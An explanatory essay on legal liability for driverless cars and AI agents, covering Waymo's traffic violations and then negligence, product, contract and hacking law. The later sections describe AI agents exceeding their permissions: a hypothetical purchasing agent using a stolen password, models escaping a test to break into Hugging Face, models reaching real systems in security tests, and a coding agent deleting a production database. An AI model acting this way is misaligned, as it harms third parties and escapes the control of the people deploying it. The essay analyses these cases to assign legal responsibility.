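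Under the Act, the "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in the car and could take over the driving. While the car drives itself, that person is immune from prosecution for how it drives but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity can end if the car signals the person to take over and they don't respond in time. For cars with no user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, a separately licensed operator must deal with breakdowns and other problems during the journey.

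If the car does something that would be an offence for a human driver, the regulator can order the authorised entity to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Like California's law, the British law targets the company, but it also allows fines. A company that fixes its software promptly might pay nothing. It's too early to judge the results, because the government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

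Germany's road traffic law, amended in 2021, requires a person to oversee a driverless car. The car's holder, roughly the person or firm that keeps and uses it, must maintain it and make sure that somebody acts as technical supervisor. The supervisor doesn't have to be in the car. When the car can't continue without breaking the rules, it can propose a manoeuvre for the supervisor to approve, and the supervisor must be able to switch the driving system off.

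| Law | Who answers | Sanction | Who can change the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, officer's notice | Manufacturer of the driving technology | No fine, but the state can restrict or revoke the permit | The manufacturer |
| California, parking or camera ticket | Registered owner | Fine | The owner, only if it is also the developer |
| Texas | Owner of the driving system | Ordinary traffic fine, and the state can suspend a company's authorisation | The owner of the system, if it is also the developer |
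| United Kingdom | Authorised self-driving entity | Orders to correct the fault, fines, loss of authorisation | Usually the authorised entity |
| Germany | Holder and technical supervisor, each for their own duties | Fines for neglecting those duties, loss of the operating permit | The manufacturer |

In Germany, the holder and supervisor are responsible for their own failures, such as skipping maintenance or ignoring a warning from the car. This fits the view of the German traffic lawyers who thought the constitution was an obstacle to general owner liability. If the software takes a corner too fast even though the holder has maintained the car and the supervisor has been attentive, neither has obviously neglected a duty, and neither can change how the software drives. The holder must still compensate anyone the car injures, whoever was at fault. If nobody is hurt, the main pressure on the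 manufacturer comes from the federal motor transport authority, which approves the vehicle and can withdraw that approval.

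## Have penalties made a driverless fleet change its software?

Waymo ought to be an easy case for owner liability because it owns and deploys thousands of cars and develops their software. If fines don't get Waymo to change its software, fining a family with one driverless car is unlikely to get that car's software changed.

Waymo's cars have a record of breaking three kinds of rules. San Francisco tickets them for illegal parking, at about $115 a ticket. In Austin, Texas, the school district sent the company $300 citations for cars that passed stopped school buses, while federal regulators investigated the same behaviour. In November 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways because they kept driving into construction zones.

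### Parking tickets in San Francisco

Waymo received 589 parking tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and another 4,131 in 2026 by 19 July, according to Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026). The fines came to $65,065 in 2024 (about $110 a ticket) and $957,008 from January 2025 to mid-July 2026 (about $115 a ticket).

Waymo's San Francisco Bay Area fleet also grew, from more than 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 by July 2026, so those totals alone don't show that the fines did nothing.

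| | 2025 | 2026, to 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 4,178 | 4,131 |
| Tickets per week | 80 | 145 |
| Cars in the Bay Area | 800 | 1,200 |
| Tickets per car, at a yearly rate | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| Fines per car, at a yearly rate | $600 | $720 |

On these figures, tickets per car rose by about 20%, which is too little to mean much. The calculation uses 800 cars as the average for 2025 and 1,200 for the first half of 2026. If the 2025 average was 650, each car got 6.4 tickets that year and there was no increase. The fleet figures also cover the whole Bay Area, while the tickets come only from San Francisco. And each car may have driven more miles in 2026, in which case tickets per mile could have fallen. Still, there's no sign of the large drop one would expect if the company had set out to stop its cars parking illegally.

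The obstacle to a fix is more likely to be the inconvenience to passengers than the cost of writing the software. At the 2026 pace, the tickets cost Waymo about $870,000 a year in San Francisco alone, so under the fix-or-pay inequality a $1 million fix that ended them would pay for itself in about 14 months. But a robotaxi has to stop near its passengers, and on a busy street the nearest legal space may be a block away. The fines come to about $2 per car per day, or 14 cents a ride if a car gives 5,000 rides a year, and plenty of passengers would pay more than that to avoid the walk. This is partly guesswork, since the published totals don't separate pick-ups from cars left too long in one place.

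Waymo says it is cooperating with the city and learning from its cars' mistakes, but so far the consequence of a violation seems to be only a $115 penalty. Like the parents at the Haifa day-care centres, the company has had plenty of time to learn this.

### How Waymo's cars came to pass school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing, and stay stopped. In 2024 the Austin Independent School District put cameras on all 519 of its buses to catch violations. The camera company filters the footage, the district's police decide whether it shows a violation, and the registered owner gets a citation by mail. For Waymo's cars, that owner is Waymo LLC, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. The same cameras, rule and fine therefore apply to software and human drivers, which makes Austin the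 closest thing to a test of owner liability on a driverless fleet.

Waymo's cars already had a feature to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles when a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how they predicted what other road users were about to do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form for a software recall, in which a company notifies the US road safety regulator of a safety defect and fixes it with a software update.

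The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, one car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it. Waymo detected the incident through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation. Between 25 September and 14 November, the same fault led to 12 citations.

In October, Waymo's engineers found out why their cars were passing more school buses. On 30 October a company safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and all 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November. That was eight weeks after the first known incident.

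The cost of the citations can't have prompted this work, because 12 of them came to only $3,600. The citations may have helped the engineers find the fault, but the district had been slow to notice the problem. Its bus drivers hadn't reported any Waymos, and it reviewed its footage only after a federal investigation into an incident in Atlanta, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened that investigation on 17 October, after someone filmed a Waymo going around a stopped bus as children got off. Waymo's report doesn't give the day in October when its engineers started, so they may have begun before the investigation or because of it.

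### Violations after the fix

On 5 November Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. Two weeks later the district's lawyers replied in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025) that the district now had 19 violations on record, about 1.5 a week, five of them since Waymo's letter. In one of them, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

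Those five violations were weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, and the update did not reach every car until 17 November, so some or all of the five cars may still have been running the old software.

Later violations are harder to excuse because they came after Waymo had tested its cars with school buses. In early December the district lent the company seven buses and a parking lot, where it tested two cars for four hours. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, as saying Waymo then had "another two or three violations". The district recorded violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought its total to 24.

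The fix may have helped, but the numbers are too small to be sure. Four or five violations occurred in the eight weeks after 17 November, and about three of those weeks were probably school holidays. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, the remaining five or so school weeks would have produced about eight violations. If nothing had improved, the chance of seeing five or fewer would still have been roughly one in five.

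The violations continued partly because the recall addressed one particular fault, in which a car stopped or began to stop and then moved off too early. Hafezizadeh said some of the cars hadn't stopped at all. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of the 19 violations in Austin either had another cause or hadn't yet led to a citation that the company had linked to it. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026), a count that starts three months before the faulty release.

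The violation on 12 January had a different cause again. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates crashes and recommends improvements, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on while the stop arms were still out.

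A new release of the driving software wouldn't necessarily prevent that mistake. Waymo might instead have to train its remote workers better, or keep a car stopped when its sensor data conflicts with the worker's input. Owner liability works quite well here because Waymo gets the citation whether the software or the worker was at fault, and the company can correct either. Under driver liability, somebody would first have to decide which of them was driving.

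### Did human drivers learn faster?

Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the Austin ISD police, thought the citations worked on people but not on Waymo. He told The Texas Tribune (2026), "The Waymos were not learning, and that was concerning to us." In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, he said that about 98% of people who got a citation in the first semester didn't get a second, while Waymo had received 24.

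The 98% figure is weak evidence that tickets teach people to stop, because most drivers wouldn't get a second citation within a few months anyway. Suppose drivers illegally pass a school bus once every 25 semesters on average and ignore citations. A driver who gets a citation has, on average, half the semester left, so the chance of another that semester is half of one in 25, or 2%. The other 98% of cited drivers would finish the semester with a single citation, the same share as in Austin, without having learned anything.

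The average driver breaks the rule even less often. A separate article in School Transportation News reports that one in 263 ordinary vehicles had illegally passed a bus. If every vehicle had that same chance and citations had no effect, about 99.8% of ticketed owners would not get a second ticket. The actual share was a little lower, presumably because some people drive past school buses every day and others almost never do.

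Comparing one person with a whole fleet creates a further problem. If a courier company had 100 vans, and each driver passed a stopped bus once every 25 semesters, the company should expect four citations a semester. If it got one, the chance of at least one more would be over 90%. The district would see the company as a repeat offender even though its drivers were no worse than the people in the 98%.

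Waymo's record also looks different when violations are counted by car. The article in School Transportation News reports one violation for every four vehicles, which implies about 100 Waymos in Austin. If the 24 violations had been spread at random among those cars, about 21 cars would have had at least one, and only two or three would have had more than one. Nearly 90% of the ticketed Waymos would then have counted as deterred, because they had no second violation.

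Pickford still had a point. Unlike the courier drivers, all the Waymos run the same policy, so it's reasonable to expect a citation for one car to improve how the rest drive. A test of this would measure the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which a Waymo passed it illegally. It would compare that share before and after the citations, or before and after the fix, and make the same comparison for human drivers.

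Suppose Waymo's cars met 500 stopped buses a week in October and illegally passed an average of 1.5, a rate of 0.3%. If they met 1,000 a week by the following autumn and still passed 1.5, the rate would have halved, but the district would have received as many videos as before. Waymo could probably count its encounters from its logs. Unlike the Czech camera data, the footage of suspected violations that the district's police review doesn't show how many drivers obeyed the rule.

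There's better evidence that Austin's cameras changed human driving. The district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year and now sees a little over 7,000, a drop of about 30% or more. It isn't clear how the district counted violations before every bus had a camera, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

### Waymo's case that its cars do better

Waymo told FOX 7 Austin that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians than human benchmarks. That figure doesn't measure illegal passing, since a car can pass a school bus illegally without hitting anyone. Waymo also said it was "invested in demonstrating" that it drives better around school buses than humans do, but this is an aim, and Waymo gave no rate of illegal passes by its cars. Its safety board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the recall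 report leaves out the numbers.

The incident on 12 January illustrates Waymo's argument well. A Waymo and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus illegally, and four of the five went by while the Waymo was still stopped. Human drivers commit nearly all of Austin's violations, and Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault covered by its recall.

By contrast, the comparison in School Transportation News finds that Waymo had 65 times as many violations per vehicle as ordinary motorists. That figure overstates the difference, because a robotaxi may drive around the city most of the day while many private cars sit parked or rarely go near the district's buses. But for Waymo's cars to be as good as average, each would have to meet 65 times as many stopped buses as an ordinary vehicle does, which seems like a lot. They were probably worse than human drivers around school buses that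 autumn, though by much less than a factor of 65.

### What happened in 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to review whether an earlier recall had fixed the problem. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was fully in place, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query could lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed.

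The fix didn't end the violations, but the cars may still have improved. Although most incidents came after the fix, that period has been much longer than the two months in which the faulty release was in wide use. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen from ten to three. The regulator keeps the total confidential, so nobody outside can calculate the actual rates. Waymo's fleet has also grown, which would add incidents even if each car drove better.

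Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Federal investigators had added an incident on 25 March to their inquiry, according to Talk1370. About 20 weeks of school fell between then and early November. At the previous autumn's rate, Austin alone would have sent Waymo around 30 citations in that time. If the company's statement is right, its cars have improved a great deal, even allowing for some violations that no camera caught.

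That would mean the company needed about two months to correct the fault it had found and another four to stop the citations. All 24 violations in Austin would have cost it $7,200. By March it had faced fines, two federal investigations, a recall and months of bad press, so the citations can explain only a small part of why it changed its software.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon, which was the one step that would certainly have worked immediately. Waymo refused, saying it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). With about 100 cars, the pause would have removed more than 800 car-hours of service a day. If each of those hours was worth $9 to the company, one day's pause would have cost more than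 all 24 citations.

The district could ask Waymo to operate less, but its fine gave the company almost no reason to agree. A narrower restriction, such as keeping cars away from known bus stops at pick-up times, might have been much cheaper.

### Construction zones on freeways

In Phoenix in April 2026, Waymo cars drove past freeway ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Because the cars all share a driving policy, one would expect several to make the same mistake on the same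 day.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It began updating the software on 16 June and returning to freeways on 25 June. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* quotes a company statement stressing that the restriction and the recall of 3,871 vehicles were voluntary. A passenger later described one of the cars "freaking out" as the lanes merged, but Waymo's safety committee had met within a day, so press coverage probably had little to do with its first decision.

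The update didn't stop the incidents in closed lanes. Waymo recorded eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. An officer had to swerve in front of it, and the video spread widely.

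California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed Waymo's permit on 11 November to keep its driverless cars off freeways, calling the cars an imminent hazard. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the department wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before the restriction is lifted. The department has given no date for lifting it.

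The order became public on 17 November, and at about the same time Waymo stopped using freeways everywhere it had been driving on them (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin). On 20 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a problem Waymo had fixed before filing. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on that software, and its interim remedy was to remove the cars' ability to use freeways.

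The permit restriction kept Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes before anyone had written a fix, as the company's own pause in May had done. In June, Waymo judged its update good enough to return to the freeways, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. This time Waymo has to persuade the department before its cars can return, and it loses freeway fares until then.

The restriction also stops thousands of safe trips. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. If those figures hold on freeways, sending passengers back to human drivers could cause more injuries than it prevents. But the figures cover all of Waymo's driverless miles, so they are weak evidence about the danger to people working behind cones. None of the 11 incidents in October and November injured anyone, but a single incident could do so when workers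 are in the lane.

### What moved the company?

The size of the fines doesn't explain how Waymo responded. It paid by far the most in fines for parking, where there is the least sign of change. It paid a few thousand dollars at most over the Austin school buses and produced a fix within weeks. In May, it took its cars off freeways within a day, with no freeway fine or order reported.

These fines were all small, so they don't show that fines can't work. A $115 ticket is about what a human driver might pay, and Waymo can weigh it against the fares from convenient pick-ups. Nobody has tried charging the company $3,000 for each illegal stop, which at the 2026 rate would come to more than $22 million a year in San Francisco.

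Regulators probably mattered more. In an email on 24 November 2025, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during school hours and whether it had a suitable software fix (Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on the recall eight days later, and the agency sent a longer list of questions the day after that (Shepardson (2025), *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*). Waymo called the recall voluntary, and nobody had ordered it. But the company had been under investigation for six weeks, and a regulator's power to demand a recall can be enough to bring one about. Every car already had the correction by then, so the recall mainly put the fault and the remedy on the public record.

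The timing of the freeway pause suggests that publicity played some part. California restricted the permit on 11 November, but Waymo paused nationally only when the order became public six days later. If the danger alone had persuaded Waymo, it could have left the freeways in Phoenix and Miami on the 11th. But it may have needed the time to decide, or it may have expected other states to follow California. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 vehicles, about five times its present fleet, and it needs regulators and the public to accept that, so a threat to the expansion could easily matter more to it than all the fines it has paid.

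These explanations are hard to separate because Austin's citations coincided with a federal investigation and videos of children near moving cars. The heavier sanctions also applied to the more dangerous behaviour, so a company that ignored penalties and cared only about safety would have responded in much the same order, dealing with construction zones and school buses quickly and leaving parking for later. The fixes also varied in difficulty. Waymo could trace the school-bus fault to one release, whereas recognising every arrangement of cones on a freeway is a much more open-ended problem.

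The known cases may also make fines look less effective than they are. If Waymo gets two tickets for an illegal turn and corrects the software the same week, nobody writes about it, so the public record mostly contains cases where the first response failed.

The usual way to test whether a penalty changes behavior would be to change it in one place and leave it alone elsewhere. If Austin raised its school-bus fine to $3,000 and Atlanta didn't, researchers could compare human drivers in the two cities. But Waymo's cars in both cities would normally run the same software, so a fix prompted by Austin's fine would improve the driving in Atlanta too, and the comparison would show no difference even if the fine had worked. Researchers would have to compare several companies with large fleets, or look at something a company can set city by city, such as where its cars are allowed to stop.

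## Who is liable when an AI agent breaks the law?

With AI agents that buy goods, negotiate, write messages or operate computers, the developer and the deployer are often different companies, unlike at Waymo.

Suppose a furniture maker sets up a purchasing agent that runs on another company's AI model. An employee tells it to get 5,000 hinges by Friday as cheaply as possible, but the supplier has reserved its remaining stock for someone else. The agent finds a password that one of the supplier's salespeople once sent by email. It logs into the salesperson's account, releases the reserved hinges and gives the furniture maker a large discount. The supplier loses $60,000, most of it spent investigating the break-in and securing its systems. Nobody at the furniture maker or the model company told the agent to do any of this.

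In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a controlled test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Vorys' *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Agent Escape and Attempted Intrusion of Hugging Face*, the models were looking for information that would help them do better on the test.

As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law has a general rule that automatically makes deployers pay for their agents' violations, the way a camera ticket goes to a car's registered owner. The supplier has to use kinds of claim that mostly predate AI agents.

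### Was the furniture maker careless?

To win a negligence claim, the supplier has to show that the furniture maker owed it a duty of care, was careless, and so caused a foreseeable loss. Courts judge carelessness roughly by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose the agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $60,000 break-in. Blocking it from using passwords the furniture maker didn't issue would cost $500 a year in delays and cut the chance to 0.5%, preventing $900 of expected harm a year. Leaving the block off therefore looks careless. If the block was on and the agent got around it, the furniture maker might owe nothing.

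The best-known example of a deployer losing this kind of claim is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of getting their ticket, but another page on the airline's website ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02. It read Air Canada's defence as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline had to take reasonable care that it was accurate.

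The small-claims ruling against Air Canada over its chatbot doesn't settle whether companies are liable for their AI systems, though people often treat it as if it did. It doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. An airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won.

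Moffatt was also Air Canada's customer, so the airline owed him a duty of care. The furniture maker has a similar relationship with its supplier, but the model company has probably never dealt with the supplier. Many courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses between strangers, and most of the supplier's $60,000 loss is purely financial.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

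California has barred the argument that Air Canada seemed to be making. Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, these defendants may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An analysis of the bill for the Legislature gave the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient, where the defendant might otherwise try to avoid liability by claiming that the system acted independently.

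The law removes only one defence. The hinge supplier would still have to prove carelessness. The furniture maker and the model company could still argue that they didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was more to blame.

The model company is barred from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it can still make the rather similar argument that nobody could have predicted what the agent would do. That argument should get weaker as incidents accumulate. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable, and as evidence of poor safeguards. After the Hugging Face break-in, it is hard to call an agent's use of a stolen password far-fetched.

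Suppose the supplier gets past these obstacles, and a jury assigns 60% of the fault to the furniture maker, 25% to the model company and 15% to the supplier, whose salesperson emailed a password. The supplier could then recover $51,000. In California, where defendants are jointly liable for financial losses, it could collect the full amount from either company and leave the two to settle the split between themselves.

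### Treating the agent like an employee

If a human buyer had broken into the account to get the hinges, the furniture maker would probably have had to pay even if it had been careful. Vicarious liability can cover even acts the employer has forbidden. If it were extended to AI agents, the supplier would not have to prove that the furniture maker set its agent up badly.

Vicarious liability holds one party responsible for another's wrong. Software has no legal duties, so it can't commit a wrong for which its owner could be held responsible. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law on people who act for others, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court could still hold the owner vicariously liable by analogy, but it would be making new law.

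Courts can also reach that result by treating what the AI does as the company's own act. On 9 June 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google argued that users know AI makes mistakes and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "the defendant's own statements" (Heaton, 2026, *You can't blame the AI*).

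Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders support the ruling in their essay *AI and Liability* (2026). They argue that an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and that a company that would be liable for a human writer's errors should be liable for the software's. Their view fits the hinge case quite well, since the break-in served the furniture maker's purposes. But Google had both built and deployed its system, so the Munich court didn't have to choose between a developer and a deployer.

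### Treating the model as a product

Product liability is the most direct way to hold the model company liable. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still covers older ones. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. A court can presume a defect if one seems likely and the AI system is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving it.

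None of this helps the hinge supplier, a company that lost $60,000, because only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes and property used only for work. If the agent had broken into a private seller's account and wiped her family photographs, she might have a claim.

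In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which might have filled part of the gap by helping businesses as well as individuals prove negligence. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The supplier's claim therefore depends on the ordinary negligence law of the EU country where it sues.

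In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. They also generally refuse to award product liability damages for purely financial losses, so the supplier would face much the same problem there.

### What the contracts say

The supplier's simplest claim may be for breach of contract. If the furniture maker had an online trading account, the account's terms probably prohibited using other people's passwords. A company that breaks a contract usually has to pay damages even if it wasn't careless, so the supplier wouldn't need to investigate how the agent worked.

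Contract law also covers agents' ordinary purchases and negotiations. Nearly all US states have adopted a model law under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the deal. If the agent had only overpaid for the hinges, the furniture maker would normally be bound by the price.

The furniture maker would then try to recover the money from the model company, but business software contracts commonly limit what the seller has to pay. If the limit is one year's fees, and those are $12,000, the furniture maker bears at least $48,000 of a $60,000 judgment. The company that bears the loss may or may not be able to stop the agent from doing it again.

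| Route | Who would probably pay | Must the supplier prove carelessness? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The furniture maker, perhaps the model company | Yes | The loss is purely financial |
| Employee analogy | The furniture maker | No | Software isn't legally an employee |
| EU product liability | The model company | No | Businesses can't claim |
| Contract | The furniture maker | Usually not | It depends on what the terms say |

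### Offences that require intent

A person who knowingly used the salesperson's password would have committed a crime. The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, applies to people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation. Victims can also sue under it, so the supplier, like prosecutors, would have to prove intent.

Nobody in the hinge case had that intention. The employee meant to buy hinges, and the model company meant to sell a useful model. The agent broke in, but the law doesn't recognise software as having a mind that could be guilty. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) describes the typical rogue agent as one that uses methods nobody authorised to pursue the goal it was given.

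An agent's logs may well contain a plan with a step such as "log in as the salesperson", but that plan isn't evidence of what the furniture maker intended. It can also be misleading about the agent. By early August 2026, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during security tests. In some of those tests the prompts told the models that their environment was simulated, as Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) explains, but a configuration error had left them connected to real systems. A person who sincerely believed the systems were simulated would have had a good defence.

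Techdirt compares these incidents with the Morris worm of 1988, a program that spread further than its author, Robert Morris, expected and disabled part of the early internet. A jury convicted him under the same statute. The difference is that Morris meant his program to enter computers he had no permission to use. He didn't mean to crash them, but the appeals court held that intending the unauthorized access was enough to convict him.

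The most important American ruling on agents so far is about who accesses a computer when an agent does the work. The AI company Perplexity sells a browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and sued under the hacking statute when Perplexity didn't. According to a news report on Stockopedia, one of the judges asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

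On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted an order that had barred Perplexity's AI assistant from Amazon. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's reasoning that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The user, not Perplexity, had therefore accessed Amazon's computers. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

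In the hinge example, this reasoning would probably protect the model company and treat the furniture maker as the one that accessed the supplier's computers. It still wouldn't establish intent, because nobody asked the purchasing agent to go into the salesperson's account, whereas Perplexity's users had asked the assistant to go to Amazon. The ruling is also narrow, since it concerned a temporary order and the court said it wasn't deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as in tort. The court also noted that Amazon could still set terms for its own users.

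A lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in may test how the law applies when there is no separate user. On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer, or causes it to be accessed, without permission. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit relies on AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

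AB 316 stops a company from arguing that its agent acted alone, but it doesn't establish that the company knew what the agent was doing. The nonprofit therefore needs evidence of what people at OpenAI knew. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the nonprofit's allegation that the company knew hundreds of agents were running out of control. OpenAI may have another argument, because AB 316 refers to harm to the plaintiff, and OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit.

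The company's knowledge would matter in the hinge case too. If a manager at the furniture maker had seen in the logs that the agent had twice used other people's passwords, and left it running because the prices were good, a court could much more easily conclude that the company knew what the agent was doing. Awkwardly, this rewards a company that never reads its logs.

### Should hacking by an agent be an offence without intent?

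Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that no prosecutor had brought charges over the Hugging Face break-in by mid-October, and that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators". In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) agrees that Congress may need to act, because the present law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

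Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson thinks his agency, which polices unfair business practices, can use its existing powers. In September he said he would resist treating AI tools as people. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, notes that this is one official's view and not yet law.

Legislators could drop the intent requirement, as they have for red-light tickets. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes doing so in part. Users would be strictly liable for an agent's crimes where the risk was common knowledge, but knowingly bypassing a model's safeguards would be an offence requiring intent. Developers would face strict liability offences for harm to the public and for systemic risks. Krook also considers punishing the agent itself but finds this impractical.

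The argument for keeping the intent requirement is that it protects people who use ordinary tools in ordinary ways. The Ninth Circuit worried that Amazon's theory could expose shoppers to criminal liability for using an agent. A $100 red-light ticket without proof of fault is tolerable partly because the penalty is small and carries little stigma, whereas people can go to prison for violating the hacking statute.

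A legislature could take a middle course and follow the Dutch rule in Falk's case, which made the owner pay without accusing him of anything. It could make the furniture maker pay a civil penalty for what its agent did, without calling the company a hacker.

### Who should pay?

Legal scholars disagree about who should be liable. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) starts from the rules for human agents but warns against copying them too closely. Under those rules, the more independently an agent works, the less likely its principal is to be liable. If the same rules applied to software, a company could reduce its liability by supervising its software less.

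Kolt would instead look at who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. That depends on who had the results of safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who has money and technical skill. Kolt also borrows an American rule that makes people liable for carelessness in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" an agent. In the hinge case, the furniture maker could be liable for choosing a model with a bad safety record or for letting it act without approval, and the model company for how it trained the model.

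This covers much more than the moment of the break-in, and it puts some responsibility on everyone who made a relevant choice. But someone still has to be shown to have been careless, and the evidence can be hard to untangle. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small software company, in about nine seconds. Brinsa notes that PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules. The company had also left a working access token where the agent could find it, and the cloud platform didn't ask anyone to confirm the deletion. One firm had made the coding tool and another the model. A court would have to decide what each company should have done, which could easily cost more than the database was worth.

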